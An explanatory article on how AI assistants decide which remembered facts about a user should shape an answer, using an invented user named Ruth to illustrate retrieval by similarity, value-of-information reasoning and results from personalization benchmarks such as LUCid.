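# Deciding which facts about a user are relevant before tailoring an AI's answer

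## What an assistant knows about its user, and where the choice is made

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can keep information about a person from one conversation and use it in the next. A *user fact* is any statement about the user that the assistant holds or infers, such as a preference, circumstance, belief or group membership. *Memory* is the store of user facts carried over from earlier conversations. *Relevance selection* is deciding, for each new request, which of those facts should affect the answer. It is a separate problem from storing facts and writing a tailored reply, although all three are usually called personalization. An assistant can make a mistake by letting user facts affect an answer they should not affect (*over-personalization*) or by ignoring a fact that should have changed the answer (*under-personalization*).

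Ruth, an invented user, has talked to her assistant for a year. It has stored eight facts about her: she has a peanut allergy, is 67, is a nurse, is Lutheran, likes answers in bullet points, divorced recently, thinks her city should cap rents, and loves jazz. This week she asks for a Thai dinner menu for six guests, then how much ibuprofen she can take for a sore knee, then whether rent control makes housing cheaper. The table marks the facts that should affect each answer.

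| User fact | Thai dinner | Ibuprofen | Rent control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut allergy | yes | – | – |
| Age 67 | – | yes | – |
| Nurse by profession | – | yes | – |
| Lutheran | – | – | – |
| Likes bullet points | yes | yes | yes |
| Recent divorce | – | – | – |
| Favors capping rents | – | – | – |
| Loves jazz | – | – | – |

Thai cooks use a lot of peanuts, so the allergy rules out part of the menu. Ibuprofen carries a higher risk of stomach bleeding and kidney trouble for older people, so her age changes the advice, and because of her training the answer can use clinical terms. Ruth has an opinion on the rent question, but the evidence is the same whoever asks, so only her liking for bullet points is relevant to that answer. Some cells are debatable. For example, a host might enjoy a jazz playlist with the menu, though Ruth didn't ask for one. Her divorce is irrelevant to all three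 requests, but it would be the most relevant fact if she asked about rewriting her will.

### From conversation to answer

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, divide personalization by a large language model (LLM) into three stages. The system extracts facts about the user from past conversations, selects the ones that should influence the reply to a particular request, and writes an answer that uses them. They count a personalized answer as successful only if it improves on the generic one.

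Mistakes in extraction leave the assistant with wrong information about the user. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a Google report on the Gemini feature that draws on a user's email, photos and other Google data, describes someone who buys heavy metal tickets as a birthday present for a brother. The system finds the receipt, assumes the user likes heavy metal and starts suggesting concerts. Facts also go out of date. In an example from *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 account of changes to ChatGPT's memory, a user who is back home from Singapore asks for takeout that is still open and gets a list of all-night places in Singapore. A missing fact is harder to notice than a wrong one, as when Ruth mentions her allergy in passing and the system never saves it.

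At the selection stage, an assistant can go wrong even if all its facts about the user are true. Venkatachary describes a fan of coffee shops who asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops, and a runner with an upcoming marathon who asks about socks and is shown only running socks. The assistant would make the same mistake with Ruth if it opened its answer about ibuprofen with sympathy about her divorce. It would make the opposite mistake if it ignored the allergy in its memory and put satay with peanut sauce on the dinner menu.

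An assistant can select the right facts about a user and still fail to use them when it writes the answer. Zhang and colleagues describe answers that open with a phrase such as "Given your interest in machine learning" and then continue as they would have for anyone. In Ruth's case, such an answer would greet her as a 67-year-old nurse, then give the standard adult dose without mentioning age.

If the system puts satay on Ruth's menu, it may never have stored her allergy, it may have stored the allergy but not selected it as relevant, or it may have selected it and then written a careless recipe. Each cause needs a different repair, and Ruth cannot tell from the menu which one applies. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may list sources below a personalized answer, and the user may be able to mark a source as relevant or not relevant, but the list may not show every factor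 that shaped the answer.

### What real memories contain

Ruth's profile is tidier than a real one. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined ChatGPT data donated by 80 users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who had requested it under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users, an average of about 32 each.

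ChatGPT created 96% of these entries without being asked. The researchers searched the message that triggered each entry for words such as "remember", "save" or "forget", and found a request in only 84 cases. A keyword search will miss requests in unusual wording, but it would have to miss a great many to lower the share much. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, an informal analysis that the author calls a first pass, found an even higher share, 99.4%, among 12,112 entries from 766 users. Because users did not ask ChatGPT to save most of these facts, a fact's presence in memory is poor evidence that the user wants it to shape later answers.

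Dash and colleagues also report that 28% of the entries held personal data as the GDPR defines it, and that 7% fell into the law's special categories, which include health, religion and political opinions. Health was the most common of these, and 35% of participants had some health information in memory. OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled the entries. On a sample of 100, it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time, so the 28% is approximate.

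The same model found psychological insights in 52% of entries, and here it matched people more closely, at 93%. But the category is broad. It includes one user's fear of failure over career decisions and another's loneliness despite having friends and family, but nearly three quarters of the psychological entries record "desires", which the researchers define to include preferences and goals. Ruth's liking for bullet points would count. Similarly, about 65% of entries in Garimella's larger collection held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. About 6% of entries identified real people other than the user, such as children, spouses and coworkers, so a system has many opportunities to repeat the mistake with the concert tickets.

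Most entries are based on something the user wrote. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each entry with the user's full history, and it rated 77% as stated or paraphrased there, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and the resulting entry read "User likes Nirvana." Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not see.

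Developers can also settle part of the question in advance by not storing certain facts. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude does not by default save topics such as health, religious beliefs or politics, though users can switch them on. The company's example of the benefit is a gluten allergy that Claude recalls when it suggests recipes. Under the default setting, Claude would not have Ruth's religion or her view on rents in memory to use in an answer, but it would also not have her peanut allergy, the one fact that makes the dinner request dangerous.

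### The whole profile, or a few entries

A language model can't access stored facts unless something puts them in its *context*, the text it receives before it writes. The context includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and any added material. There are two common ways to add facts about the user to it.

The simpler way is to put in everything. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a benchmark for the misuse of memory, write the design as

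p = [M ‖ q],

where M is the full list of memories, q is the user's request, and the double bar means that one text follows the other. System prompts that outsiders have extracted suggest, they report, that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually load a fixed set of memories in this way at the start of each conversation. All eight of Ruth's facts would then sit above her question about ibuprofen. No separate component performs relevance selection in this design. The model does it implicitly while writing, and leaves no list of the facts it relied on.

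The surrounding instructions can affect which facts the model uses. In *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026), an experimental comparison of memory systems, one prompt instructs the model to apply remembered rules and preferences even when the current request gives no cue for them. That works for Ruth's preference for bullet points, but it could also let her view on rents influence the answer.

Loading everything works for short lists. It fails once the store includes years of mail and photographs, which, as Venkatachary notes, often exceed Gemini 3's context window of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) by orders of magnitude. The second design therefore retrieves a few entries for each request, most often by comparing embeddings. An *embedding* is a list of numbers, typically hundreds of them, that a trained model computes for a piece of text. Training arranges these lists so that, if one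 pictures each as an arrow, texts with related meanings point in similar directions. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two arrows align:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists, divided by the product of the two arrows' lengths. It is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

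A simplified example represents each text with two numbers, the first for food and the second for medicine, though the numbers in real embeddings aren't labeled this neatly. Let the dinner request be (1, 0), the peanut allergy (4, 3) and the nursing career (5, 12). The allergy scores 4/5 = 0.80 against the request and nursing scores 5/13 = 0.38, so a system with room for one fact fetches the allergy.

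*ProAgentBench* (2026), a test of assistants that offer help unasked, uses the plain form of this method. It copies the five past events closest to the current situation by cosine similarity word for word into the prompt. A fixed number can let in too many facts or too few. With a quota of five, Ruth's question about rent control would bring in five facts where the table has one. A fact that ranks sixth cannot affect the answer, however much it matters, whereas the whole-profile design would have included it in the prompt.

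Many systems mix the two. *AtomMem* (2026) describes one that first decides whether a request needs user attributes, then ranks them by similarity and keeps the top few. The system in *MemLens* (2026) keeps a preference profile permanently in the system prompt and retrieves further memories, reordering them by an estimate of how useful each has been. Among commercial assistants, Claude stores its memory as a set of short topics and searches past chats separately, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. OpenAI says that ChatGPT looks for personal context when it is likely to improve a response, and Google says in *Personal Intelligence* that Gemini determines whether past chats or connected apps could help. Neither company's description explains how its system decides.

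### Measuring the choice

Six of the 24 cells in Ruth's table are marked yes. Suppose an assistant judges the same 24 pairs of fact and request, marks 12 as relevant, and is right about five of those. *Precision* is the share of its picks that are correct, 5/12 or 0.42. *Recall* is the share of the truly relevant pairs it found, 5/6 or 0.83. An assistant with low precision tends to over-personalize, and one with low recall tends to under-personalize. Researchers often combine the two measures into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.56 here.

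Simple accuracy is a poor guide because most facts are irrelevant to most requests. The assistant above agrees with the table on 16 of 24 cells (67%), while a system that ignored all of Ruth's facts would agree on 18 (75%).

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two judges would reach by chance. A quarter of the cells in the table are marked yes, and the assistant answers yes for half, so they would agree by chance on 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.5 of the cells. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, (0.67 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.33. The system that ignores everything gets a kappa of zero. The 74% agreement between GPT-4o and people in the ChatGPT memory study is not corrected for chance.

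Real assistants can behave much like the invented one. Zhang and colleagues compared models with the majority vote of three people on which facts were relevant. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a recall of 0.82 and a precision of 0.33, so it found most of the facts people considered relevant but also selected about two irrelevant facts for every relevant one. Agreement, measured by average kappa, was 0.43 among the three people, 0.60 among five language models, and only 0.30 between models and people. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that they have chosen well, and because people agree only moderately, no system should be expected to score near 1.

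Relevance labels cover only the selection stage. To grade finished answers in bulk, researchers often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores language models' answers according to written instructions. In Pulipaka and colleagues' benchmark, the judge rates how badly memory has distorted an answer, from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counts as a failure. If ten answers to Ruth received 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, the failure rate would be 40%. If people reading the same answers objected only to the last two, the judge would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.5, and the true failure rate would be 20%. Judges and people do disagree in practice. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people rated personalized answers lower than every LLM judge did.

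## When a fact is relevant: it changes which answer is best

The marks in Ruth's table rest on common sense. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, gives an explicit rule. A fact about the user is relevant to a request if learning it changes which answer has the highest expected value for the user. The *expected value* of an answer is its average worth across the circumstances the user might be in, weighted by probability.

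Suppose a new user asks for a Thai recipe and the assistant has two candidates. A peanut satay is worth 10 to a user without a peanut allergy and −100 to a user with one. A peanut-free recipe is worth 8 to either user. If 1% of users are allergic, the satay has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9. This is higher than the peanut-free recipe's 8, so an assistant that knows nothing about the user should suggest the satay.

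If the assistant learns that the user has an allergy, the best answer changes from the satay, now worth −100, to a recipe worth 8, a gain of 108. If it learns that the user has no allergy, the satay is still the best answer and the gain is 0. The assistant doesn't know beforehand which it will learn, so checking is worth 0.01 × 108 + 0.99 × 0 = 1.08 on average. It should check if the burden on the user is less than 1.08.

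This average is the *value of information*. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to AI agents and trace it to work by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer (1961) and Ronald Howard (1966). In their notation,

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b).

Here θ stands for the user's possible circumstances, b for the probabilities the assistant gives them, and U(θ, a) for how good answer a is in circumstance θ. The second line averages over the replies y the user might give to question q, and b_y is the assistant's set of probabilities after reply y. In the example, V(b) is 8.9. After checking, the average is 0.01 × 8 + 0.99 × 10 = 9.98, so the difference is again 1.08. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a decision framework for assistants that offer help unasked, states the corollary that a question has no positive value if the user's reply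 would not change the assistant's beliefs, permissions or valuations of its options.

Under this rule, whether a fact is relevant depends on what the assistant would have answered without it. If an allergic reaction counts as −1,000, the satay's expected value drops to −0.1, so the assistant would suggest the peanut-free recipe by default. Learning that the user has an allergy then doesn't change the answer, but learning that the user has no allergy does, for a gain of 2. So it is often clearer to ask whether an attribute, such as allergy status, is relevant, meaning that at least one of its possible values would change the answer. Allergy status is relevant in both versions of the example.

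### Tone, combinations and duplicates

Ruth's preference for bullet points doesn't change which recipe is best, so it is relevant only if a recipe in bullet points and the same recipe in paragraphs count as different answers. But if every difference in wording makes a new answer, almost any fact will be relevant to almost any request. Estimating how much a fact improves the answer is therefore more useful than deciding only whether it is relevant. Using bullet points might be worth half a point to Ruth, compared with 108 points for taking the allergy into account.

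Facts about style can also change the content of an answer. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) measured how often models left a critical item out of their answers. With neutral memories, the rate was 4–16%. A memory that described the user as anxious and bad with numbers, but contained no request about how to answer, raised the rate by 7 to 12 percentage points in three models, compared with irrelevant memories. Such users may well want a gentler tone, but a gentler answer that omits a warning leaves them worse off than the generic one. Any estimate of how much following a style preference helps the user therefore has to account for what the answer leaves out.

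Some facts are relevant only in combination. Suppose the AI's memory of Ruth also includes two separate entries, one saying that her nephew is allergic to shellfish and the other that he is staying with her this week. Neither entry changes the dinner menu by itself, but together they rule out prawns. A system that scores entries one at a time can discard both. Whether a stored preference is relevant can likewise depend on the user's current situation. *PairPref* (2026) uses pairs of test cases with the same preference and request but different situations, so that the preference should guide only one of the two answers. For example, Ruth's preference for bullet points suits an answer she will read on a screen, but not one she plans to read aloud to her mother over the phone.

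Other facts duplicate each other. If one entry in Ruth's memory records her peanut allergy and another records that she carries an adrenaline pen for peanut reactions, either is enough to change the recipe. A developer who removes one entry at a time will therefore see no change and may conclude that both are useless, but an assistant that ignores both will suggest the satay.

Both problems disappear if the gain from a fact f is measured relative to the set S of facts the assistant already uses:

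gain(f | S) = E[U(a′) | S, f] − E[U(a) | S, f],

where a is the best answer given S alone and a′ is the best answer given S and f. The formula scores both answers in the light of the new fact. The peanut allergy gains 108 when S is empty and nothing when S contains the adrenaline pen. The nephew's allergy gains nothing until S contains his visit.

### The cost of using a fact

If learning a fact takes no time or effort, it never lowers the expected value of an ideal chooser's answer, because the chooser can still give the answer it would have given without the fact. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for assistants that ask questions.

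Unlike an ideal chooser, a language model can do worse when it is given more facts about a user. In *PACIFIC* (2026), models had to predict a user's preferences from ones the user had expressed in other contexts, and unrelated preferences in the prompt lowered their accuracy. Relevant preferences can also lower accuracy. In *PREFDISCO*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models problems with known solutions. The models solved 65.2% when they saw only the problem and 61.8% when they also saw how the user liked things explained. Accuracy fell most in competition mathematics, by 12.1%, but rose by 5.4% on common-sense questions.

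An assistant should therefore use a fact only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. Suppose bullet points are worth 0.5 to Ruth, but one more instruction in the prompt adds a 1% chance of a dosing error, which would do her 100 worth of harm on the same scale. The expected harm is 1, so the assistant should leave the preference out.

### False and outdated facts

A stored fact may be wrong or out of date. Let r be the probability that a remembered peanut allergy is real. The satay is worth 10 − 110r on average, which falls below 8 once r exceeds about 1.8%, so even a doubtful memory of an allergy should change the recipe.

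A system needs much better evidence to act on a remembered taste for very hot food than on a remembered allergy. Suppose a hot curry is worth 10 to a user who still has that taste and 4 to one who doesn't, while a mild curry is worth 8 to both. If r is the probability that the user still has the taste, the hot curry is the better choice only when 10r + 4(1 − r) > 8, which means r must be more than two-thirds. A system with one confidence cutoff for all memories will either ignore some allergies or recommend hot curries to some users who would prefer mild ones.

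An assistant that discarded old preferences after every life event would lose a lot of good information. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape et al., 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named an experience they had planned and six of their preferences that it might affect, then rated those preferences before the event and again two weeks after it. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The rate for preferences in general is probably lower, because participants picked ones they thought might change, although two weeks is too short to catch slow changes.

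The same researchers built a test from simulated six-month conversation histories. In one, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice, but never says so. Models choose among five replies, and when a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference. The best of 25 models got 52.8% right. If errors were spread evenly, the outdated reply would make up 25% of wrong answers. Its share was higher than that for all 25 models, but the average was only 29.2%. Accuracy was also only 2.7 points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of the difficulty must have other causes. One is that the researchers kept only questions that five models had failed without the history.

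A smaller experiment in the same paper isolates the problem better by showing the models only the relevant conversations. On 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 58%. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. The models had the evidence but often failed to draw the inference. People usually can draw it. When three annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, the majority picked the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases.

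An assistant may also need to infer from a fact about one part of a user's life that another part has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who cycles to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The two statements don't contradict each other, but an assistant that recommends a cycling route for this week's commute has failed to infer that the user probably can't cycle. The best model tested answered 55.2% of such questions correctly. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) reports a simpler version of the error, in which models built their answers around expired interests, such as shipping a car or planning a cruise.

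*PACMI* (2026) points out that outdated facts may remain valid as historical records, so deleting them isn't always the right fix. The cycling habit is irrelevant to this week's commute, but it would matter if the user asked how to regain their old level of fitness.

An assistant often can't tell whether a user's preference still holds. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose among replies in 500 dialogues. When the preference was settled, people chose the reply that simply acted on it 90.4% of the time. When it was uncertain, 82% of their choices were replies that asked a question, checked whether the preference still held, or offered options without committing to one. Eight models still acted on the old preference in 59% of their answers when it was uncertain and 52% when the user had revised it. In uncertain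 cases, the models picked a suitable reply from a list of four 82% of the time, where guessing would score 50%, but wrote one themselves only 37% of the time.

### What would change the answer and what should

A developer can find out whether a fact changes a model's answer by running the model with and without it. Comparing the outputs can't settle whether the fact should change the answer, because that depends on which answer is better for the user. An assistant over-personalizes if Ruth's opinion on rents changes how it describes the evidence, and under-personalizes if it ignores her peanut allergy when planning a menu.

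Information scientists argued about what "better for the user" means long before AI assistants existed. Cooper (1973), in *On selecting a measure of retrieval effectiveness*, held that users' own judgment of how useful a search system's output was to them would be a near-ideal measure of the system, if someone could quantify it. Soergel, in *Is User Satisfaction a Hobgoblin?*, replied that the right measure is how much the system improves the user's performance at the task. By this measure, a fact's value depends on what the user is trying to do, whatever the fact's subject. This idea is close to *situational relevance*.

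The two measures give different results for Ruth's third request. If she would be happier with an answer that supports capping rents, her opinion is relevant by Cooper's measure. It is irrelevant by Soergel's, because her task is to find out whether rent control makes housing cheaper, and a flattering answer doesn't help with that. Soergel's measure fits her question better. If she asked for a jazz playlist, the two measures would fit about equally well, because the task would be to find music she enjoys.

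### When the assistant doesn't know what the user values

The main objection to the decision-theoretic rule is that an assistant can rarely apply it. Nobody has told the assistant that this user values a good satay at 10, or that an allergic reaction is ten times as bad as a good dinner is good. Cooper had the same problem with search engines, conceded that the ideal measurement was impractical, and outlined compromise methods based on simplifying assumptions.

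One reply is that the rule can serve as a standard for judging selections even if no assistant calculates it. A reviewer who sees Ruth's profile and two menus can usually tell which menu is better for her without putting numbers on them. Rough numbers can also be enough. In the satay example, checking for an allergy is worth between 1.08 and 1.98 for any harm of 100 or more, because beyond a harm of 190 the assistant would suggest the peanut-free recipe by default. The reply is weaker where sensible reviewers would rank the answers differently.

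The other reply is that the assistant can ask, unless the wording of the request already settles the matter. In the PREFDISCO benchmark, the model has to work out which attributes matter for the task, ask the user about them, and then adapt its answer. The same person's preferences can differ between tasks. In one example, Alice wants technical terms when she studies for a medical exam and plain language when she has an emergency herself.

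Li and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 5 on every relevant attribute and weight the scores by how much the user cares about each one. If empathy has a weight of 0.7 and plain language 0.3, an answer that scores 2 on empathy and 5 on plain language gets 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.9. In 61 of 210 combinations of model and task (29%), the model's answers fitted the user worse when it asked questions first than when it gave a generic answer. Models could ask up to five questions and asked about one and a half on average, and conversations with more questions tended to end in better-fitting answers. The models date from 2025 or earlier, the users were simulated, and the benchmark covers only preferences about communication, so the 29% may not apply to current assistants or to facts like an allergy. Deciding which attributes are relevant is hard for people too. Three annotators agreed with a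 kappa of 0.46, about the same as the people in Zhang and colleagues' study.

An AI can ask fewer questions when users' preferences are correlated. People who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, so asking about one partly reveals the other. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical model on such correlations and used it to choose five questions per task. In tests based on PREFDISCO, where simulated users cared about only two to four of the attributes, the resulting answers were 80.8% aligned with users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for a language model that had learned to ask questions by trial and error.

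Their system picks the questions that most reduce its uncertainty about the user. This works when every attribute concerns how to explain something, but it can go wrong when the stakes differ. If half of all users love jazz, asking about jazz removes one bit of uncertainty, the most a yes-or-no question can remove. Asking about an allergy that 1% of users have removes only 0.08 bits. Yet for the Thai recipe, the allergy question is worth 1.08 and the jazz question is worth nothing.

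Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model estimate how much each possible reply would improve the final result. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, their method satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model that other researchers trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

These estimates are only as accurate as the model's probabilities. Dong and colleagues used a similar method, which asks a question only if its estimated value exceeds a fixed penalty for the burden on the user. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But when the penalty for each question in a guessing game was very high, it still asked too many and did worse than a system that asked none. The models' probabilities were also less reliable for medical diagnosis, where mistakes do more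 harm, than for guessing animals. The experiments used preset lists of actions and questions, whereas a real assistant has to think of the right question before it can estimate its value.

Sometimes it is better to answer first and let the user object. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method asked fewer questions and relied on the corrections. That would work for Ruth's menu if she notices the peanuts when she reads it before cooking, but not for her ibuprofen question, because she may take the dose before anyone finds the mistake.

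## Why similarity to the question is a poor test of relevance

A fact's value depends on how much it improves the answer, but retrieval systems usually rank facts by how closely they resemble the request. This difference wasn't visible in the earlier example with two-number embeddings, because the fact about peanuts and the request about a Thai dinner were both about food.

Ruth's question about ibuprofen shows the problem. Suppose each text gets a third number for everything other than food and medicine, so that her request is (0, 1, 0), her nursing career (5, 12, 0), her peanut allergy (4, 3, 0) and her age (0, 5, 12). The similarity to the request is then 0.92 for her career, 0.60 for her allergy and 0.38 for her age. A system with room for two facts would pick her career and her allergy, even though her age should change the advice and her allergy shouldn't. Lowering the cutoff enough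 to include her age would still include the allergy.

Ruth's opinion that her city should cap rents is more similar to the rent question than anything else stored about her, but it should not affect the answer.

### Four kinds of relevance

Information scientists have long known that a document can match a search and still be useless. Saracevic (1975), in *RELEVANCE*, reviewed the field's competing definitions and treated relevance as a measure of how effective the contact is between a source of information and its destination. Saracevic (1996), in *Relevance reconsidered*, counted eight views of relevance in that review and proposed a shorter list. Borlund (2003), in *The concept of relevance in IR* (information retrieval), and Saracevic (2007) both distinguish algorithmic relevance, topical relevance, pertinence and situational relevance.

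*Algorithmic relevance* is the match a system calculates between a query and a stored text, such as the 0.60 for Ruth's allergy. A text has *topical relevance* if it is about the same subject as the request, whatever match the system calculates. For example, Ruth's opinion on rents is topically relevant to her question about rent control.

*Pertinence* relates information to what the user already knows, so it favors information that is new to the user. It fits documents better than facts about the user, because Ruth already knows her own age. But it applies to the finished answer, since a nurse gains little from being told what an anti-inflammatory drug is. *Situational relevance* relates information to the user's task or problem, and one of its criteria is usefulness in making a decision. For the ibuprofen question, Ruth's age is situationally relevant and her allergy isn't. Borlund reports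 that many researchers consider situational relevance the most realistic kind of relevance to users.

Saracevic adds *affective relevance*, the relation between information and a user's goals and emotions. One criterion for it is satisfaction. Ruth's opinion on rents is relevant by this criterion, as it is by Cooper's measure.

Researchers disagree about whether a text must be on topic to be useful. Saracevic describes Soergel's scheme, in which information must be topically relevant to be pertinent, and pertinent to be useful. But Soergel counts anything that can help answer the question as topically relevant, so Ruth's age would count. Other researchers hold that useful information can be off topic. Don Swanson and Neil Smalheiser, for example, used the medical literature to connect phenomena that nobody had linked before, and clinical tests later confirmed the connections.

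In *The IIR evaluation model*, Borlund (2003) proposes a way to measure how far a system's ranking differs from what users need. Test users receive a cover story, such as being a new graduate who wants a job in industry, and judge documents against that situation instead of the words of the query. The cosine formula then measures how well the system's scores match theirs. Suppose that, for the ibuprofen question, Ruth rates the usefulness of her career as 0.5, her allergy as 0 and her age as 1. Similarity search scores these facts 0.92, 0.60 and 0.38, which gives a cosine of 0.65 with her ratings. Giving all three facts the same score would produce a higher cosine, 0.77.

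Saracevic distinguishes *weak relevance*, which is topical matching, from *strong relevance*, which requires interpretation. In 2007, he associated weak relevance with systems and strong relevance with people. Language models can also draw inferences, so experiments are now needed to determine how much strong relevance a system can find.

### How closely the needed facts resemble the request

Okite, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *LUCid*, argue that most personalization benchmarks can't answer that question, because the past conversation a model needs usually resembles the request. Their measure of this, *Proximity Advantage* (PA), is the share of requests for which the needed conversations are more similar to the request than a randomly chosen other conversation is:

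m_i = c̄_i − cos(E(q_i), E(s⁻))

PA = (1/N) Σ 1[m_i > 0].

Here q_i is one of N requests, E turns a text into its embedding, and s⁻ is a random conversation, from the same history, that isn't needed to answer the request. The term c̄_i is the average cosine similarity between the request and the conversations that are needed. The bracket equals 1 if the margin m_i is positive and 0 otherwise. A PA of 50% means similarity does not distinguish needed conversations from the rest.

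The table shows this for four requests Ruth might make. It uses single facts instead of conversations, and the scores in the last two rows are invented.

| Request | Needed fact | Random other fact | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai dinner | Peanut allergy, 0.80 | Nurse, 0.38 | +0.42 |
| Ibuprofen dose | Age 67, 0.38 | Peanut allergy, 0.60 | −0.22 |
| Jazz playlist | Loves jazz, 0.90 | Nurse, 0.05 | +0.85 |
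| Rewriting a will | Recent divorce, 0.45 | Lutheran, 0.15 | +0.30 |

Three of the four margins are positive, so PA is 75%. However, the average can hide a missed fact. If the ibuprofen row listed both facts that affect the content of the answer, nursing at 0.92 and age at 0.38, their average of 0.65 would exceed the allergy's 0.60. PA would rise to 100% even though her age still ranks below the allergy.

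PA is 98.7% for PrefEval, which tests whether models follow users' preferences; 97.8% for LongMemEval, which tests memory across many conversations; and 91.2% for PersonaMem, a test of changing user profiles. It is 61.1% for ImplexConv, whose designers put the evidence in conversations that don't resemble the request. Okite and colleagues conclude that similarity search can largely solve the first three. That is probably a little too strong, because PA compares the needed conversation with only one other. If the needed conversation beats 97.8% of the others in a history of 200, about four still rank above it.

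### How LUCid separates need from similarity

LUCid contains 1,936 requests whose best answer depends on the user's field of work or study, age group, country, religion or culture, health, or preferred communication style. The researchers wrote 859 of the requests themselves and took or adapted the rest from chat logs and other benchmarks. No request mentions the attribute, so the model has to infer it from past conversations. For example, one user asks which sports are best for cardiovascular health. In an earlier conversation about Martin Luther King, the same user recalls watching the "I Have a Dream" speech on live television, which is evidence that the user is a senior.

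For each attribute, the researchers assembled conversations that reveal it indirectly. They kept the one least similar to the request, or the five least similar if the inference requires several. They filled the rest of the history with the conversations most similar to the request, drawn from a pool of about 700 that reveal nothing about the user. The histories contain 30, 50, 200 or 500 conversations, and the largest has about 620,000 tokens.

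This selection lowers PA to 51.2%. PA is only 22.1% on LUCid-Hard, the 895 requests that depend on age group, country or religion, so the needed conversation is usually less similar to the request than another conversation chosen at random.

### Results for retrieval and reranking

The researchers tested retrieval on histories of 200 conversations. A standard search with the retriever Contriever put a needed conversation in its first five results for 26.9% of all requests, but for only six of the 895 hard ones (0.67%). Five conversations picked at random would include a needed one about 2.5% of the time. With ten results, five other retrievers succeeded on 1.5% to 5.8% of hard requests, while random picks would succeed on about 5%.

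Retrieval depended heavily on how much more similar the needed conversation was to the question than the other conversations were. With ten results, recall fell from 86.6% to 13.0% as that advantage shrank, and was between 2% and 7% once the other conversations were more similar on average.

Some systems condense the history into notes, then search the notes. With five results, two of these systems found the needed conversation for 2% and 3% of hard requests. With 30 results, one of them reached 50.6%, compared with 1.2% for the standard search. Condensing a history seems to help considerably, but only if the assistant can read many results.

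Many systems also use a *reranker*, a second model that reorders the retrieved texts before the assistant reads them. To test this step alone, the researchers gave rerankers 30 conversations that always included the needed ones. GPT-5.4-mini placed them in its top ten 40.3% of the time overall but only 8.2% on hard requests. Two models built for reranking scored 24.9% and 13.3% on hard requests. Shuffling the list would put any given conversation in the top ten a third of the time.

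In a new prompt, the researchers asked the language models whether each conversation would change how the response should be written, and warned them that important ones might be off topic. That question is close to the decision-theoretic rule for relevance. On hard requests, the new prompt raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 8.2% to 12.3% and that of Qwen-3.5-27B, an open-weight model, from 12.9% to 34.9%. Qwen's new score is about what shuffling would achieve. The researchers ran Qwen with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have lowered its score.

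### Results when the model sees everything

The researchers also tested models without retrieval, by giving them all the user's messages, and only those, from histories of 50 conversations, about 9,000 tokens. An LLM judge decided whether each answer suited the user's attribute. On a sample of 100 answers, its verdicts agreed with those of two human annotators at a kappa of 0.83. The table gives the share of suitable answers under four conditions.

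| Model | No history | Full history | Only the needed conversations | Attribute stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.474 | 0.514 | 0.705 | 0.945 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.469 | 0.493 | 0.782 | 0.954 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.427 | 0.572 | 0.804 | 0.964 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.461 | 0.490 | 0.744 | 0.954 |

Giving GPT-5.4-mini the full history raised its score by only 0.04. Removing the irrelevant conversations added another 0.19, and stating the attribute outright added 0.24 more. Removing the irrelevant conversations therefore closed less than half of the gap between giving the full history and stating the attribute, because the model didn't infer the attribute from the relevant conversation that remained. For the other three models, it closed more than half.

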